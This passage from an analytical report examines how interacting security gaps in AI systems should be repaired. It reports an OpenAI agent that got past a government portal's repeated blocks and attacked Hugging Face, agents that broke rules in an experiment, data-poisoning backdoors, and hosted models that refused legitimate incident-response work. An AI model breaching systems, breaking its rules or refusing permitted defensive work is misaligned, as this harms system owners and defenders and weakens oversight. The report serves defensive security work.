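| The agent breaches the portal, between about 4 and 5 am | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
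| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the responsible agency | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |

The agent needed about an hour at most, while detection took up to 54 days and notification at least 29 more. The breach fails the containment test by a factor of roughly 2,000, even before counting the agency's own response. OpenAI's new targets of 30 minutes for an alert and 30 for a decision might not have been enough either, since together they are about as long as the agent took. For a harm this quick, the portal's own defences or an automatic block would have had to stop the agent.

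Faster notification could still have prevented further harm. The weakness remained in the portal for 88 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days, a delay it attributes to validating and investigating the facts. When the party that detects a failure can't repair it, the response time has to include the time it takes to tell someone who can. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

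The agency's systems had also failed to detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way through. Those blocked requests could have served as a warning if somebody had been watching for them, but when Albanese announced the breach, the government did not yet know why its systems had missed it.

The cause on OpenAI's side is also partly inferred. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and the company found the breach only through a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. A record of the agent's actions had therefore existed since June, but nobody had examined it. Limited monitoring of research runs would explain the delay, as it does in the Hugging Face case, but the released documents show only when OpenAI recorded the breach, not why it took so long to find.

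## Why interacting gaps are hard to fix separately

A company that finds several gaps usually assigns each one to the team that runs that part of the system. This works well if the gaps are independent, because each repair prevents the same amount of harm whatever the other teams do. But the value of repairing an interacting gap depends on which other gaps are open, so even a careful team can badly misjudge how much harm its repair prevents.

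### What two teams would measure

Suppose one team is responsible for keeping an agent's rules in its context window, and another decides which tools the agent has. In their experiment on lost rules and forbidden tools, Ying and colleagues found that agents broke a rule in 55% of runs with both gaps open and in 9.33% with the rules intact and the tool available. Without the tool, they never did. Each team wants to know how many percentage points its repair takes off the failure rate, and the answer depends on how it sets up the test:

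| How each team tests | Restoring the rules | Removing the tool | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the other gap closed | 0 − 0 = 0 | 9.33 − 0 = 9.33 | 9.33 |
| With the other gap open | 55 − 9.33 = 45.67 | 55 − 0 = 55 | 100.67 |

Making both repairs lowers the rate by 55 points. The interaction contrast is 45.67 points of that. The effects in the first row were measured with the other gap closed, so their sum leaves the contrast out and is 45.67 points too low. Those in the second row were measured with the other gap open, so their sum includes the contrast twice and is too high by the same amount.

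Testing with the other gap closed is the more dangerous mistake and the easier one to make, since engineers normally test one part while everything around it works properly. The rules team would see no benefit from its repair and might cancel it. Each figure in the second row is correct for a company that makes only one repair, but adding them would credit the two teams with preventing more failures than there were runs.

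### Dividing the credit

A company may still want a single figure for each repair, for instance to divide the cost between two departments. Game theory offers one in the Shapley value, which averages each repair's effect over every order in which the company could make the repairs. Ying and colleagues do not calculate it, so the figures below are a new calculation from their published rates. Two repairs have two possible orders:

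- If the company restores the rules first, the rate falls by 45.67 points, and removing the tool then takes off the last 9.33.
- If it removes the tool first, the rate falls by all 55 points, and restoring the rules then takes off nothing.

credit for restoring the rules = (45.67 + 0) ÷ 2 ≈ 22.8 points

credit for removing the tool = (9.33 + 55) ÷ 2 ≈ 32.2 points

These do add up to 55. They also equal the average effects that Ying and colleagues report for the two factors, because the other gap was open in exactly half of their runs.

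The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share costs but a poor guide to what to repair next. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected loss from theft of the office assistant's customer list is $30,000 a year. The theft requires injection, broad access and free sending, so closing any one of these gaps prevents the whole loss. Each gap comes first in a third of the possible repair orders, so each repair gets $10,000 of credit. If every repair costs $15,000 a year, a company that compares cost with credit will make none of them, even though any one would save $30,000. After the first repair, the other two prevent no further thefts, though they may prevent other harms.

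### Choosing which gap to close

When a theft requires several conditions at once, the company can choose which one to remove, as it can under Meta's Rule of Two. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection, but an administrator may be able to restrict the assistant's file access in an afternoon. If the conditions are independent, halving the chance of any one of them also halves the expected number of thefts, so the company can pick whichever is easiest to halve.

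The easiest repair may not be the most reliable. In the experiment, removing the tool eliminated violations, while restoring the rules left a violation rate of 9.33%. But on the ten later tasks, restoring the rules prevented every violation. A company could therefore rely on pinned rules for most tasks and remove the tool only where agents ignore a rule they can see. Removing a tool also loses its benefits. That loss was small in the experiment because the agent could always finish safely without the forbidden action, but employees need their office assistant to be able to delete files.

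Fixing one gap is enough only if every route to the harm depends on it. The customer list could be stolen through email or through outside images. Holding emails for approval or blocking outside images prevents no thefts on its own, because the other route stays open. If two teams each test one fix while the other route is open, both will report that their fix doesn't work, even though the two fixes together would stop the thefts.

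According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers in the breach by OpenAI's agents exploited two separate flaws in its dataset processing to run their own code, and the company closed both. If either flaw was enough alone, closing only one would have done little to keep the attackers out. Most of the agents' actions failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but Hugging Face says AI agents can test more paths than earlier attackers and replace a failed one faster. Blocking one of several routes therefore helps less against an AI attacker than against a slow human one.

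When several gaps cause harm only in combination, a company may fix more than one of them so that a single repair can fail without causing harm. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. It works poorly when the repairs share a cause of failure, like the two safeguards controlled by one administrator's setting. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases. Even if a shared fault disables all ten only 1% of the time, the combined failure rate is about 1%, a hundred million times the independent figure.

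Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI models behave as intended with seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. One of the conditions is an unwillingness to spend money or give up performance for safety, which could also weaken several of a company's safeguards at once. The analysis is theoretical and includes no failure rates. Dung and Mai advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if they fail somewhat more often. The same advice makes sense for a company choosing a second repair. If the assistant's model sometimes obeys hostile emails, a second model that screens the mail may fail on the same wording, so limiting which files the assistant can open may be a better choice because that limit doesn't depend on wording.

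The company also has to keep the part closed. Suppose it holds every outgoing email for approval but doesn't fix injection or broad access. A year later, the sales department asks for automatic replies to customers. Granting this harmless-looking request would bring back the full risk of theft. The debt cards for injection and broad access should therefore name the approval step as the reason the company tolerates those gaps, so that anyone who wants to remove the step can see what depends on it.

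### Repairs that weaken another property

A repair can also open a new gap. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys the side effects of defences built into machine-learning models, mainly classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

One of these defences is adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. Developers train the model on altered copies of its training records as well as the originals. The training also makes it easier for an outsider to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that the person was a patient at a clinic. The model memorises the altered copies, so the original records influence its answers more, and its behaviour on them differs more from its behaviour on new records.

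Another defence, outlier removal, deletes unusual records from the training data because records planted by an attacker often look unusual. The model would have memorised many of these outliers, so deleting them protects the people they describe. But after retraining, the model memorises other records instead, and the people those records describe become more exposed.

Duddu and colleagues propose that memorisation and overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on its training data than on new data, explain most of these side effects. To predict one, they look for a factor that the defence changes and the attack depends on. Fairness training, for example, makes a model's answers differ less between social groups. Attackers who try to reconstruct a person's data from those answers do better when the answers differ more between groups. Duddu and colleagues therefore predicted that fairness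 training would make reconstruction harder, and an experiment supported this. The method needs expert judgement when several factors suggest different outcomes.

Defences can also interfere with each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies two causes. A later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one relies on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. For instance, some developers plant odd examples in the training data so that they can recognise a stolen copy of the model by its odd answers. Adversarial training suppresses the influence of those examples, so the developer may no longer be able to prove the theft. Two defences are not necessarily compatible just because they act at different stages, such as before and during training. A rule that assumed they were scored 36% on 30 new combinations, on a measure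 where guessing scores 50%. A method that also checked for the two causes of conflict scored 86%.

Defences for language models have similar side effects. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models, each with a defence against harmful content, bias or privacy leaks, and measured how the defence had changed the other two risks. Of 166 comparisons, 83 showed a statistically significant increase in another risk and 45 a significant decrease. If the defences had no side effects, about eight comparisons would have reached significance by chance. Some of the significant changes were small, under 2% in one case. No model had more than 13 billion parameters, so the proportions may not hold for the largest models.

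The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. The same safety training made a small Llama model's judgements about privacy 28% worse and a larger one's 9% better. To check whether any retraining would raise other risks, Meng and colleagues retrained models on mathematics problems in four cases where a defence had raised another risk. The risk rose much less than it had with the defence in two cases and fell in the other two, so the defences probably caused most of the increase.

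A quick test may not detect that fixing one safety gap has made another worse. After one defence made a Mistral model forget harmful material, the model did no worse than before when asked directly for private information. But when Meng and colleagues used prompts designed to extract email addresses from its training data, it revealed 60% more of them than before. In five selected cases, they reduced such damage by leaving unchanged the parts of the model that affected both risks. The defence still met its target, and the change offset 35% to 196% of the added risk, where a figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence.

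A helpful side effect can also disappear when conditions change. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, studied differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. They planted records in the training data of a language model to create a backdoor, a trigger word that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Differential privacy isn't meant to stop backdoors, but it did when there were few planted records:

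| Planted records (out of 67,349) | Backdoor success with ordinary training | Backdoor success with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

The noise limits the effect of any one record, but not the combined effect of thousands of similar records. A team that tested only the smallest attack might decide it no longer needed a separate defence against backdoors, which would leave it with almost no protection against the largest attack.

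### Safeguards that hindered an investigation

A safeguard in one company's product can also slow another company's response to an attack. After detecting the July breach, Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done from a log of their thousands of actions. It first tried leading models available only through their providers' servers. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face says, they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's later technical report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini.

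Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. The company then finished in hours work that would usually take days, and the attackers' data, including the login details in it, never left the company's systems.

A provider that tests only whether its model refuses to handle attack code would count these refusals as successes, since a real attacker might submit the same material. The refusals did harm only because someone else was dealing with an emergency. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that OpenAI had loosened the same kind of safeguard on the agents that carried out the attack, so the restrictions applied only to the defenders.

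Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. Because it specialises in AI models, it was unusually well placed to run a replacement. A hospital or a small manufacturer might have been delayed for much longer, and that delay would count as response time in the containment test.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, gave similar advice in comments to SecureWorld and said that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. Such a programme can keep the safeguards in place for everyone else, but it helps most if defenders join before they need it.

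### Gaps with different owners

The gaps behind the Hugging Face breach belonged to at least four organisations. OpenAI had loosened safeguards on the models and failed to isolate them. The agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in JFrog's program Artifactory. Forlini reports that they then launched the main attack from an unsecured service that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to the public. The flaws in dataset processing were Hugging Face's. The Modal customer could reasonably have seen its open service as a risk only to itself.

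The investigations were divided too. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI connected them only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Teams within one company can at least share information, but rating each gap's severity separately makes it easy to miss a combination. A single rating depends on an unstated assumption about whether the other gaps are open. The lost rules in the experiment would rate as harmless if the related gaps were closed and severe if they were open, and Microsoft's low rating for the invisible text in Copilot had the same weakness. It would be better to give each gap two ratings, one for the system as it stands and one for the case where the related gaps are open. A team could use the second to see which of its gaps would become urgent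 if a colleague's safeguard failed.

Separate budgets also give each team a reason to wait for another to pay, since any one of the three can prevent the theft of the customer list. If they all wait, the company keeps losing $30,000 a year. They might instead all act without consulting each other, and the company would then spend $45,000 a year to prevent a $30,000 loss.

Two teams can also each make a sensible decision that depends on the other team's safeguard. Suppose the security team accepts the risk of injection because the IT department holds outgoing email for approval. In the same month, IT drops the approval step because the security team's tests found that a new model rarely follows instructions in hostile emails. Both teams have recorded a good reason, but the approval step is gone, and the security team never meant the model's resistance to injection to be the only safeguard.

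### When separate handling is enough

Managing gaps separately still has advantages. When one team owns a gap and has a deadline for closing it, everyone knows whom to ask if it is still open afterwards. A committee that owns five gaps may spend months discussing which to close. Testing single gaps also takes fewer runs, about a fifth as many in the earlier example with low failure rates, and it catches many problems, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' harness updates. And a team that finds a gap causing serious harm should close or restrict it at once, without waiting for a joint review.

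To test whether teams can fix gaps separately, the company can use a test environment to open all the gaps that might plausibly be connected and measure the total harm. If the total is acceptable, the teams can work alone. Mistranslated Finnish and a missed clock change would pass this test easily, while lost rules and a forbidden tool would fail, with total harm at 55%. The company has to judge by the total rather than by how much each repair reduces it, because if two gaps each allow the same theft, closing only one doesn't reduce the harm, and both could look harmless.

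Joint review is worthwhile when a severe outcome depends on gaps that different teams are responsible for, or when several repairs rely on the same setting, supplier or model. It is also needed when two gaps partly offset each other, or when a repair involves retraining the model, which may affect a property that another team is responsible for.

The review needs to cover only part of the work. Each team can design and test its own repair. The owner of the joint condition can then bring the teams together to decide which part to close first, how to share the cost, and which remaining gaps the company will tolerate as a result. After the repair, the teams should repeat the tests for other properties it might affect, using attacks as well as direct questions. A team that later wants to undo the repair should need the agreement of the teams that rely on it.
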